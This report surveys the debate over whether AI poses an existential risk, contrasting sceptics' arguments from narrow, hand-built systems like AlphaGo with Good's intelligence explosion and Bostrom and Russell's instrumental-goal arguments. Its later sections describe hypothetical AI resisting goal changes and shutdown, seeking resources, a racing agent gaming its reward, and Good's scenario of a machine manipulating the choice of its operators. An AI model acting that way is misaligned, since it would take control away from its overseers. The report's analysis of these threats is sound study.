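# Narrow AI, specialist effort and existential risk: why many computer scientists dismiss the danger and others do not

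## What is narrow, what is general, and what would threaten humanity

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding a tumour on a scan. In the mid-2010s, several famous scientists and businesspeople warned that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and the question became widely argued in public. Many computer scientists replied that the idea had little to do with the systems they built. The argument depends on a few terms that people have not always used in the same way.

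### Narrow, general and superintelligent

A narrow AI performs one kind of task and cannot transfer its skill to others. A general AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most intellectual tasks that people can do, without engineers rebuilding it for each one. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. All three terms describe what a system can do, not whether it would be conscious or dangerous.

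An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A disaster that killed millions of people would not be existential if the world recovered, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be, even if it didn't kill everyone. This report uses "sceptic" to mean someone who thinks existential risk from AI is negligible or does not deserve attention now.

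Many of the systems that people argue about today are somewhere between narrow and general. A chatbot that writes working computer code, for example, is hardly narrow. It runs on a general-purpose model, which a company trains once on a broad mass of data and then uses for many tasks, so it can also draft a contract or translate from Korean. But it is not fully general, because it cannot drive a car, which most adults can learn to do within months.

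Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, has described general AI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this wording seems to leave out physical tasks such as moving about. By Hassabis's standard, then, a chatbot might count as general AI even if it couldn't drive a car.

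*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a stricter test, under which a general AI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test adapts the batteries that psychologists use on people and produces a score from 0 to 100 per cent. It covers speed, including reaction times, so it measures some of what driving requires. The AI systems of 2025 were narrower than well-educated people overall but far better at some tasks. Long-term memory was a conspicuous weakness, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a definition requiring parity across the whole range of abilities excludes those systems regardless of how much they know.

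How heavily a gap should weigh is itself a choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the choice explicit by averaging the scores with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For *n* scores the average is

((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and strength in one ability fully makes up for weakness in another. As *p* falls, imbalance lowers the score more. A system with 90 on one ability and 10 on another averages 50 when *p* is 1, 30 as *p* approaches 0, and 18 when *p* is −1. The proposal is to look at the whole curve, since no single value of *p* is obviously right. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead draws a profile that compares a system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties. One system might fall below the human median on a few faculties, another might beat the median on all ten, and a third might reach the 99th percentile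 on all ten.

So generality is a matter of degree, and whether a given system "is AGI" depends on which abilities count and how much a gap in them matters. The 2025 scores are also dated, because newer models have replaced the ones tested.

### Specialist effort and the case of AlphaGo

Much scepticism about AI rests on how much human work goes into it. That work, here called specialist effort, has five parts: framing the problem, preparing data, designing the method, setting the goal or reward, and testing the system and fitting it to its use. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, is a convenient example because its makers described it in detail.

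Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. It allows so many sequences of moves that no computer can check them all. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) recalls that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

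DeepMind's researchers framed the problem of playing Go well as two judgements: which moves deserve attention in a given position, and who is likely to win from it. They gave each judgement to a neural network, a program with millions of connections whose strengths are adjusted during training. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain that the "policy network" narrows the search to promising moves, and the "value network" estimates the winner so that the search doesn't have to run to the end of the game. The program did not have to discover the rules either. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, emphasizes that the programmers of AlphaGo and its successors knew Go and computer Go deeply and built much of that knowledge into the software.

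**Preparing data.** The policy network first learned to imitate people. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server, each paired with the move a human player had chosen, and held back a million of them for testing. Plaat lists the network's inputs, 48 layers of information about the board, including how many turns ago each stone was played, how many opposing stones a move would capture, and whether a "ladder" (a running chase across the board that beginners learn early) would work. People who knew what matters in Go chose every one of these features.

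The researchers designed their method around Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by playing out the rest of the game many times. They used a policy network of 13 layers and a value network of 14. For quick playouts they added a cruder network, which matched the human move only 24 per cent of the time but took two microseconds to choose a move, compared with three milliseconds for the main network. Some decisions were far from obvious. The team had two versions of the policy network, one that imitated people and a stronger one that had gone on to practise against itself. They used the weaker one to guide the search, perhaps because it suggested a wider range of moves. Plaat still finds that choice surprising.

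AlphaGo trained against itself using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward for results that score well. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's work, gives the reward as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every position before the end of the game. A win by half a point therefore earned as much as a win by a large margin. People set this goal when they wrote the reward rule, and AlphaGo's training could not change it.

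**Testing and tuning.** On a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the best rival programs. In October 2015 DeepMind invited the European champion, Fan Hui, to its London office, where he lost 5–0. To prepare the program for its match against Lee, the team had to tune the search's many settings, and no formula connects these to the chance of winning. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team first tried one setting at a time, with a thousand games for each value. Each value took about 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing six settings with five values each would have taken more than eight days. The team switched to a procedure that uses the results so far to pick the next values to try. Before the Lee match, tuning raised the latest version's win rate in games against itself from 50 to 66.5 per cent. The team also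 tuned a formula for allocating thinking time to suit the match rules, which allowed each player two hours and then three extra periods of a minute.

This last task was already partly automated. Engineers chose which settings to tune and a program proposed the values. Chen and colleagues report that these values were very different from those found earlier by hand.

The machine learned for itself how to play. No one gave it rules for scoring the strength of a position; Plaat notes that Go researchers had tried to find such rules and failed. After training on human games, the policy network predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, against a previous record of 44 per cent. Without any look-ahead, it won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that anyone could download, before it practised against itself and 85 per cent afterwards.

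People read this record in two ways. Silver and Hassabis cared most that AlphaGo learned by general methods, which they hoped to apply to problems such as climate modelling. Marcus saw a family of programs that could each play only one game. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, or say whether there are more black stones than white; these programs could not answer such questions and had to be retrained from scratch for a new board size. The two readings are compatible, because the first concerns the method and the second the finished product. By the definition above, AlphaGo was a clear case of narrow AI. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced in *AlphaGo Zero* that AlphaGo's successor needed neither the human games nor the hand-made features, so some of the effort that went into the original turned out to be unnecessary.

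### The warnings of 2014, 2015 and 2023

The sceptics were responding to particular people, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In December 2014 Hawking, who spoke through a computer, answered a question about the new software that predicted his next word. The BBC reported his reply under the headline *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself ever faster, and people, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The report also noted that Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat", and it included a milder view from Rollo Carpenter, who had created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within the next few decades and thought people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long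 time".

An open letter followed on 12 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, drafted it, and more than 150 people initially signed, including Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind and many academic AI researchers. The letter was much calmer than the headlines. It raised the hope of ending disease and poverty and called for research on making AI beneficial and avoiding its pitfalls. A longer accompanying document did raise the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni signed the letter too, though he thought one-sided coverage of the risks was giving his field a bad name, and he became one of the best-known sceptics. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the signer expected a catastrophe.

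The Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023 left less room for that. Its single sentence calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Silver and Demis Hassabis, who had announced AlphaGo together seven years earlier, also signed. Further warnings came in September 2026.

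### Three questions and four positions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether present AI systems threaten humanity, whether later ones could, and whether anyone should do anything about it now.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Hawking told the BBC that the primitive AI of his day had proved very useful, and in the same interview he said he feared what might come after it. A person can agree with him about later systems and still think that work on the problem now is wasted, because the danger is too far off or because nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. Someone else may think disaster quite unlikely and still want research to begin at once, because research costs little and extinction is permanent. The fact that a Go program cannot hurt anybody answers the question about present systems only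 for Go programs, and it takes further argument to show that later systems will be safe or that research should wait.

Four positions recur in the dispute. Many computer scientists have dismissed the danger because, as they see it, every working system does one task and takes specialists years of work. Their critics reply that the limits of present systems are weak evidence of what later ones will be able to do. Other people think that narrow systems could themselves contribute to a catastrophe, whether or not general AI is ever built. Some people expect very capable AI but are not worried, because they believe it would stay under human control.

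## The first argument for dismissal: every system is built by hand for one task

The computer scientists who dismissed the danger in the 2010s argued mostly from their own work. They knew how long it took to build an AI system and how little the finished system could do, and they suspected that Hawking and Musk did not. They made the case in a Stanford University report, in the profession's magazine, in lectures and interviews, and in an often-repeated remark about Mars.

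### The Stanford panel of 2016

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts about every five years to assess the field. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first panel, whose seventeen members included Oren Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, another well-known sceptic.

AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) described AI technologies as "highly tailored to particular tasks". Each application typically took "years of specialized research and careful, unique construction". Its panel knew of no approach that amounted to general-purpose AI, and gave this as the reason progress differed so much between fields such as transport and health care.

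The panel also found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to do so soon. It worried more that if society treated AI mainly with fear, development might slow down or go underground, and work on making AI safe would suffer too.

These findings have a narrow scope. The committee that oversees AI100 had asked how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel looked at eight areas of city life, from transport to entertainment, and left out military uses because of the urban focus. Existential risk was not one of the eight, so the sentence about humankind is a judgement by well-informed people about the next fifteen years, made without a separate inquiry into the question. The panel went further in the overview, saying that a race of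 superhuman robots is not on the horizon "or probably even possible", but gave no argument for the second claim.

### Bundy on the many kinds of intelligence

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, answered Hawking by name in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He argued against the idea of a "singularity", the point when AI would overtake human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted it for about 2045 by projecting the growth of computing power. Bundy replied that progress also depends on new algorithms and the new concepts behind them, which faster machines do not supply.

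Bundy objected mainly to the idea that AI will overtake human intelligence. That idea assumes that intelligence is a single scale, like IQ, with every animal species at some point on it and AI climbing steadily past them. Following the philosopher Aaron Sloman, Bundy held that intelligence has many dimensions. On this view, AI systems are unlike any animal because they are extremely good in very small areas and useless elsewhere.

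He gave four examples. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not move a piece on a physical board. Tartan Racing, a driverless car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won a contest in 2007 and could do nothing except drive. IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM was adapting it for medicine, publishing and talking toys, but Bundy expected each version to be just as narrow. AlphaGo, like Deep Blue, needed a person to move its pieces. (Bundy dates Deep Blue's victory a year too early and AlphaGo's five months too early, which makes no difference to his point.)

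Bundy used the name "Big Switch" for a program that passes each task to whichever narrow system can do it. He reported the general view that this would not be enough to make a general system, because people routinely combine several mental processes on a single task. Researchers agreed that a general system would need common-sense reasoning, and many problems in that area looked intractable. Bundy had lived through several waves of excitement about AI and did not expect the latest one to succeed where the others had failed.

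Bundy thought the real danger came from machines that are too stupid. When a program beats everybody at Go, people assume that it must be clever in other ways and trust it with work it cannot do. A diagnostic program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it does not cover. He wrote that such errors threaten individuals but not humanity, except when machines are in charge of weapons of mass destruction. He wanted designers to build systems that recognise the limits of their competence and warn their users.

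### Etzioni on human work

In the public lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni (2017), who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked who does the work in machine learning. He explained that people first choose the categories, such as cats and dogs. They then collect examples, turn each one into a list of numbers and label it. Only after this does a statistical algorithm search the labelled data for a pattern, which it uses to classify new pictures. Etzioni called this final step "the last mile of learning".

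The following year, MIT Technology Review reported from its own conference that, according to Etzioni, 99 percent of machine learning is human work. The report does not say what he was counting, and hours, money or decisions would each give a different figure, so the number is best taken as emphasis.

From this Etzioni concluded that people deserve the credit for AI's successes. In a 2020 interview, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, he called AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol "a human victory". He made the same case in a 2020 article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces in full with a critic's objections between the paragraphs. He wrote in the article that people construct each system "manually and separately", and that even AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned world-class Go in a few hours, had hardly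 broadened its scope since 2017.

Etzioni compared machine learning to the way baby penguins "fish". The parents catch the fish, digest it and drop morsels into the chicks' mouths. By contrast, a teenager who wants to drive has a reason for learning, signs up for lessons, notices that parallel parking is going badly, practises it and takes the instructor's advice. Etzioni argued that people find and frame their own learning problems, and that no machine could do anything like this.

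### Ng and the missing path

Splinter interviewed Andrew Ng for *The case against killer robots* in February 2015. Ng had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He saw no "realistic path" from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that would "turn evil". He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms and ideas. As evidence, he cited machine translation between English and Chinese. The programs had processed far more translated text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people did.

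Ng then said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but working on it now was not productive. The comparison became famous and changed as people repeated it. Ng himself changed Mars to Alpha Centauri at a symposium in December 2015, as an organiser recalled for the Future of Life Institute. In Etzioni's lecture, the worriers want to disrupt the space programme to keep Mars from becoming overpopulated. This version adds a complaint about the harm worrying could do, which Ng had not made in the interview.

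Two other academics, Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, gave technical reasons for thinking that no path was in sight. Writing alongside Bundy in 2017, they named three things that AI lacked, a list that has since dated:

- **Learning without labels.** Nearly all the recent advances had depended on large amounts of labelled data, and most of the world's data has no labels.
- **General learning.** The advances were in specialised tasks such as recognising images, and general learning would require complex reasoning.
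- **Self-improvement.** No algorithm was improving itself in a repeating loop, which is how an "intelligence explosion" is supposed to work.

Dubhashi and Lappin concluded that most of the argument for existential risk rested on "mere logical possibility". Many disasters are logically possible, and they argued that people need a good estimate of the risk and enough understanding of the mechanism to plan for it when deciding which ones deserve a response. In their view, climate change and gene editing met this standard but superintelligence did not.

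### The argument step by step

None of these authors set out the whole argument. Assembled from their separate contributions, it goes like this:

1. Every working AI system performs one kind of task.
2. Each new task takes years of fresh specialist work.
3. So the competence that a system displays is really its engineers' competence.
4. No known path leads from systems like these to general AI.
5. Only a general system with goals of its own could threaten humanity.
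6. So concern about existential risk from AI is misplaced.

The argument was a good corrective to how many people read news about AI. If chess, driving, quiz questions and Go each took a different team several years, the four successes came from separate projects, and together they do not show that a general machine is getting closer.

AI systems were mostly narrow in 2016, although Bundy's examples make the case look stronger than it was. All four systems became famous by winning a public contest, and a team trying to win a contest has little reason to teach its machine anything else. The claim no longer describes the leading systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, is entirely about general-purpose AI.

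Bundy's picture of many-dimensional intelligence has lasted better, since a chatbot that can write software but cannot drive still has uneven abilities. But unevenness is not much protection. There may be no sensible way to rank every pair of systems, but one system can still be better than another at everything. And a system that could not drive could still be dangerous if it were far better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. The AI100 panel also thought that intelligence has many dimensions, but drew almost the opposite lesson from Bundy. It held that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind.

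Etzioni's claim that each task needs fresh specialist work fits a program that sorts labelled pictures. It fits AlphaGo less well, because the program improved a great deal by playing against itself, with nobody labelling the moves. By 2020 the claim faced a more serious challenge from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of a text. The philosopher John Etchemendy began an interview with Etzioni by asking about GPT-3, and pointed out that it did surprisingly well on some language tests without any further training for them.

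Etzioni replied that earlier programs had also led people to think human-level intelligence was near. The Logic Theorist did so in the 1950s by proving mathematical theorems, and expert systems later raised similar hopes. He thought GPT-3 was raising the same hopes prematurely, and that it did not understand a single sentence the way a ten-year-old does. This history is a good reason to be cautious about any new method, but it doesn't address Etchemendy's observation that a new task had taken very little extra work.

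Etzioni's remark about a human victory conflates credit for a system's skill with the system's dependence on its makers. Credit has no bearing on danger. A missile is no safer because its designers deserve the credit for its accuracy. AlphaGo's skill was also not simply a copy of its makers' skill, since nobody gave it rules for judging a position.

Dependence on people matters much more. If no AI system can find and frame a problem for itself, people have to do part of the work before every advance, and they can decide not to do it. That is a reason for calm as long as it remains true. The penguin comparison doesn't help the sceptic here, because chicks grow up and learn to fish. *Response to Oren Etzioni* agreed that there was no impressive example of such a system in 2020 and didn't expect one within ten years. It also noted that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had received far less spoon-feeding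 than a human child gets at school.

Ng's translation programs needed far more data than people do to learn the same thing. This is evidence that machines learn differently from people, but it doesn't show how good they can become. Etzioni himself raised this point when he discussed GPT-3. He said that a Boeing 747 is not like a bird, but both fly, and asked whether language models might be another route to intelligence.

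Bundy had used the same comparison, which he took from the cognitive scientist Maggie Boden, to argue the opposite. Aeroplanes and helicopters serve us well enough that nobody pays for an ever more accurate artificial bird, and he expected people likewise to build a "zoo" of specialised machines and no general one. This forecast was about what people would want to buy, and general-purpose models have since found many customers.

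The sceptics also disagreed about how progress happens. The AI100 panel expected gradual advances without sudden jumps in technique, though it allowed that a small improvement could occasionally lead to a game-changing application. Dubhashi and Lappin thought that breakthroughs come in irregular and often unanticipated spurts. If so, that researchers see no path today is weak evidence about what they will see in five years. Computer Go reached the top level when experts had expected it to take at least another decade.

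A version of this premise is still in use. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) highlights the third AI100 study's finding that scaling, or building ever larger models with more data and computing power, is hitting limits. This finding may prove important, but it concerns the limits of one method, and the systems in question are already general-purpose, so it does not support the claim that AI is stuck with one task at a time. *Inside the AI Index* (Stanford HAI, 2026) summarizes the same study as describing a technology that has outpaced both expectations and governance.

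In his lecture, Etzioni distinguishes intelligence from autonomy. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night have plenty of autonomy but not much intelligence. AlphaGo is the reverse, since it can choose a move but cannot decide to play a different game. This distinction explains why people who understand a Go program don't fear it, however well it plays.

However, two of Etzioni's own examples count against the premise, because they show that serious harm requires neither general intelligence nor independent goals. Computer viruses can do massive damage without being intelligent, because they copy themselves from one machine to the next. He also imagined asking a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive, only for it to delete a dataset that had taken years to assemble and had no backup. The assistant had no goals of its own and was following an instruction. Neither example comes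 close to threatening humanity. But people can also choose to give a machine autonomy, and a company with a capable system may find it profitable to let the system act without supervision.

Ng's phrase about software turning evil makes the premise look stronger than it is, because it suggests a machine would need malice to be dangerous, and he went on to talk about sentience. *Response to Oren Etzioni* argues that the worry is about AI becoming competent before anyone has made it share human values.

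### From "not imminent" to "not worth studying"

Even if all five premises were true in 2016, they show only that AI posed no danger at the time. To conclude that nobody should study the danger yet, a sceptic must also show that early work would be useless or take too many resources.

AI100 did not take that extra step. Its panel asked for more public and private funding for research on the effects of AI, including its safety. The project's founder, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, had included loss of control among its topics from the start. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) asked whether people could one day lose control of a superintelligence, how that might happen and what research would help. He thought the fears needed attention even if unwarranted, since a study might show that the feared outcomes were not feasible.

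Ng said that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, that he didn't know, and that it was too distant for him to see how to work on it productively. The Mars comparison makes this sound obvious only because people assume that a colony would fill up slowly and in plain view, so its planners could begin when the first town became crowded. Whether AI would give as much notice is disputed. A year later Ng limited his claim, saying that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). That is a reasonable choice for one engineer, but it doesn't give everyone else a reason to avoid the subject.

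Dubhashi and Lappin's better argument for waiting was that AI was too immature for anyone to assess the risk credibly or design a meaningful response. But they also praised recent papers that tied safety concerns to real machine-learning research and had started a discussion of practical methods, so by their own account some useful work could begin in 2017.

Etzioni wrote that some theorists want to prepare early for very unlikely events because the consequences would be so terrible. He objected to this reasoning and likened it to Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal had argued that people should act as if the Christian God exists, since otherwise they risk everlasting hell. In modern terms, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster and *L* is its size. If *L* is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for every *p* above zero. Etzioni pointed out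 that the same reasoning would apply to a god who sends people to hell for Christian acts, so it cannot be used to decide how to act.

This is a sound objection to arguments that rely on infinite losses and tiny probabilities, but the critic answered that the case for preparing for AI relies on neither. The critic thought the chance of human-level AI arriving soon was perhaps small but much higher than the chance of a car accident on a given day, and people wear seat belts. The critic added that preparation might take many years, so it made sense to begin well before the danger was close. The comparison with Pascal therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is about the size of *p* and how long preparation takes.

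Etzioni's own statements do not suggest that he thought the long-run probability was negligible. In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a 2016 interview in Scientific American, he said it was "absolutely" possible for AI to doom the human race on a thousand-year horizon. He put the existential risks "decades away if not centuries away". A danger decades away could arrive within the lifetime of today's adults.

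Etzioni's other reason was that talk of extinction distracts from present problems such as lost jobs and discriminatory software. This is a fair point about priorities, because attention and money are limited. It supports giving the long-term risk a smaller share, but reducing that share to zero would take a further argument. In their MIT Technology Review article *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to an earlier article by Etzioni and complained that he had not addressed the actual case for concern.

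The sceptics claimed less than their headlines suggest. Bundy's title says that smart machines are not a threat, but in the article he accepted that general AI is possible in principle. He believed that science could eventually explain human thought, and that people would then be able to reproduce it artificially. Dubhashi and Lappin also accepted that superintelligence was possible in principle. Etzioni wanted an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system, and in 2020 he said he was not recommending complete complacency.

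Peter Stone, who had chaired the 2016 panel, later wrote a list of ten priorities for the field with Horvitz and two other leaders of AI100. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) called for close study of potential catastrophes, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". This recommendation did not contradict what the panel had said about an imminent threat.

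## Why concern does not depend on what today's systems can do

Many of the people who worried about AI agreed with the sceptics that the systems of the 2010s were narrow. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. Dafoe and Russell quoted the line in MIT Technology Review in reply to Etzioni, who had attacked Bostrom's evidence about when advanced AI might arrive. Bostrom, Russell and, long before them, the statistician I. J. Good were asking what would happen if AI research eventually succeeded, which is hard to judge from the limits of a Go program.

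### Good's intelligence explosion

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, traces Good's argument back to 1959. Good, who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, wrote then that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

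Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He then remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction (reprinted in *Good 1964*, a blog post that disputes his analysis).

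Good was not trying to stop the research. His abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. His premises show that each machine could design a better one, but not that the improvements would stay large. Suppose, for illustration, that the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20. If *r* is 1.1, ten redesigns add about 159 units and growth keeps accelerating. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann described a similar threshold for machines that build other machines, with decline below it and explosive growth above. Good's definition does not fix the value of *r*, which depends on how hard the next improvement is to find.

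Good (1962) himself acknowledged another gap, which is that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, and *I. J. Good*, from Boys Who Cried AI, lists this among AI's failed predictions. He did better in guessing that the machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, since neural networks underlie today's leading systems. The missed date is a good reason to distrust his timelines, but his argument didn't depend on when the machine would arrive.

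### From a wrong goal to instrumental goals

Bostrom and Russell made an argument that would hold even if AI improved slowly. They reasoned that general AI is physically possible and that people have strong incentives to build it. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would seek power to achieve that goal, and people might be unable to correct the system.

General AI is physically possible because the human brain is a physical object that already does what a general AI would do. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell objected to the AI100 panel's remark that superhuman robots were probably impossible. He asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. Few sceptics would disagree, since Bundy, Dubhashi and Lappin had all accepted the possibility.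 But the claim is weak because it gives no date and doesn't guarantee that engineers will ever find the right arrangement.

Russell also answered the argument that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by that argument people are not smarter than chimpanzees. But chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

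The incentives to build more capable AI are money and power. According to an encyclopedia article on *Human Compatible*, Russell thinks human-level AI could be worth many trillions of dollars. Governments have a further motive. In a 1966 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, a writer named Cade predicted that any major nation led by a superior machine would dominate the world, so other nations would have to let machines make their decisions too or submit to the nations that did.

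One of Russell's examples suggests that such incentives have limits. Between 1991 and 2010, the nuclear industry added capacity at about a tenth of the rate it had reached just before the Chernobyl accident. Russell used this to argue that when a technology's risks are not managed, its benefits are lost too. The example also shows that countries can turn away from a valuable technology, but they did so after disasters from which the world recovered, and an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn that way.

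Russell objected mainly to what he called the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and a machine pursues it. AlphaGo's objective, winning at Go, left out nearly everything people care about, but this did no harm because the program could only choose moves. Russell thought nobody could specify an objective completely and correctly for a machine acting in the wider world. Even in a racing game, a program rewarded for points may circle to collect them and never finish the race (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025).

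Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis challenges the natural assumption that a really intelligent machine would see a mistake in its goal and correct it. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

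The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society for its goals would have to understand that it was causing problems. Russell replied that it might understand this and carry on, because those problems would be no part of its goal. This answers Brooks, since a program could understand an objection without caring about it. But the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It doesn't show which goals real training would produce, and Bostrom did not suggest that it did.

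Bostrom thought that systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means. A system that is still running can keep working towards its goal, and one whose goal nobody has altered will continue to pursue it. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources help with nearly any goal. These are all instrumental goals, which a system would pursue without valuing them for their own sake. Bostrom compared this to the way people fill in tax returns.

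Russell uses the same reasoning to answer Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, who saw no reason for AI to have an instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell argues that self-preservation does not require an instinct, because a machine cannot achieve its objective if someone has switched it off.

### The paperclip example

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. He suggested that well-meaning programmers might create such a machine by making a big mistake when designing its goals. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. People would be an obstacle because they might try to stop it, and their bodies would also contain material it could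 use.

Bostrom's paperclip example is meant to show that a machine could destroy humanity without hating anyone, being conscious or misunderstanding its instructions. The harm would come from a very capable machine pursuing a goal that leaves people out. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, makes the same point with a more respectable goal, solving the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that the paperclip example uses that goal because nobody is likely to give it to a machine and because it has little apparent danger or emotional weight. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports that Bostrom also wanted to expose a habit of picturing superintelligent machines as very clever human beings.

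Asking for a fixed number of paperclips would not necessarily prevent this. Bostrom considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32. After making them, it could keep using more resources to recheck its count. Each check would add a little to its confidence, so if checking had no downside, it would never have a reason to stop.

The argument depends heavily on the condition that checking carries no penalty. Suppose the machine begins with a 1 per cent doubt and each check halves it. The first check removes 0.5 percentage points of doubt, and the next three remove 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.06. If the penalty for each check equals the value of removing 0.1 points of doubt, the machine stops after three checks. In this case, a small penalty for using resources is enough to end the expansion, though somebody has to set the penalty correctly.

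Bostrom himself noted that it might not be worthwhile for a system to gather more resources if it lacks technology that makes them easy to gather, or if it has rivals of similar power. Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which is that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. By Bostrom's definition, if something raises the chance of success, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. But buying a lottery ticket raises a person's chance of becoming rich, and plenty of intelligent people who would like to be rich don't buy one.

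The paperclip example gives good reason to fear a very powerful machine that maximises a single goal and loses nothing by doing so, but it is much weaker evidence about machines with modest goals or many competing ones.

### Why people might be unable to correct it

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments. In 1970 Good explained why this might not be simple. A machine could advise its owners on whom to appoint as its operators, recommend paying them well and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace the operators with robots. Russell compared planning to "just switch it off" with planning to beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

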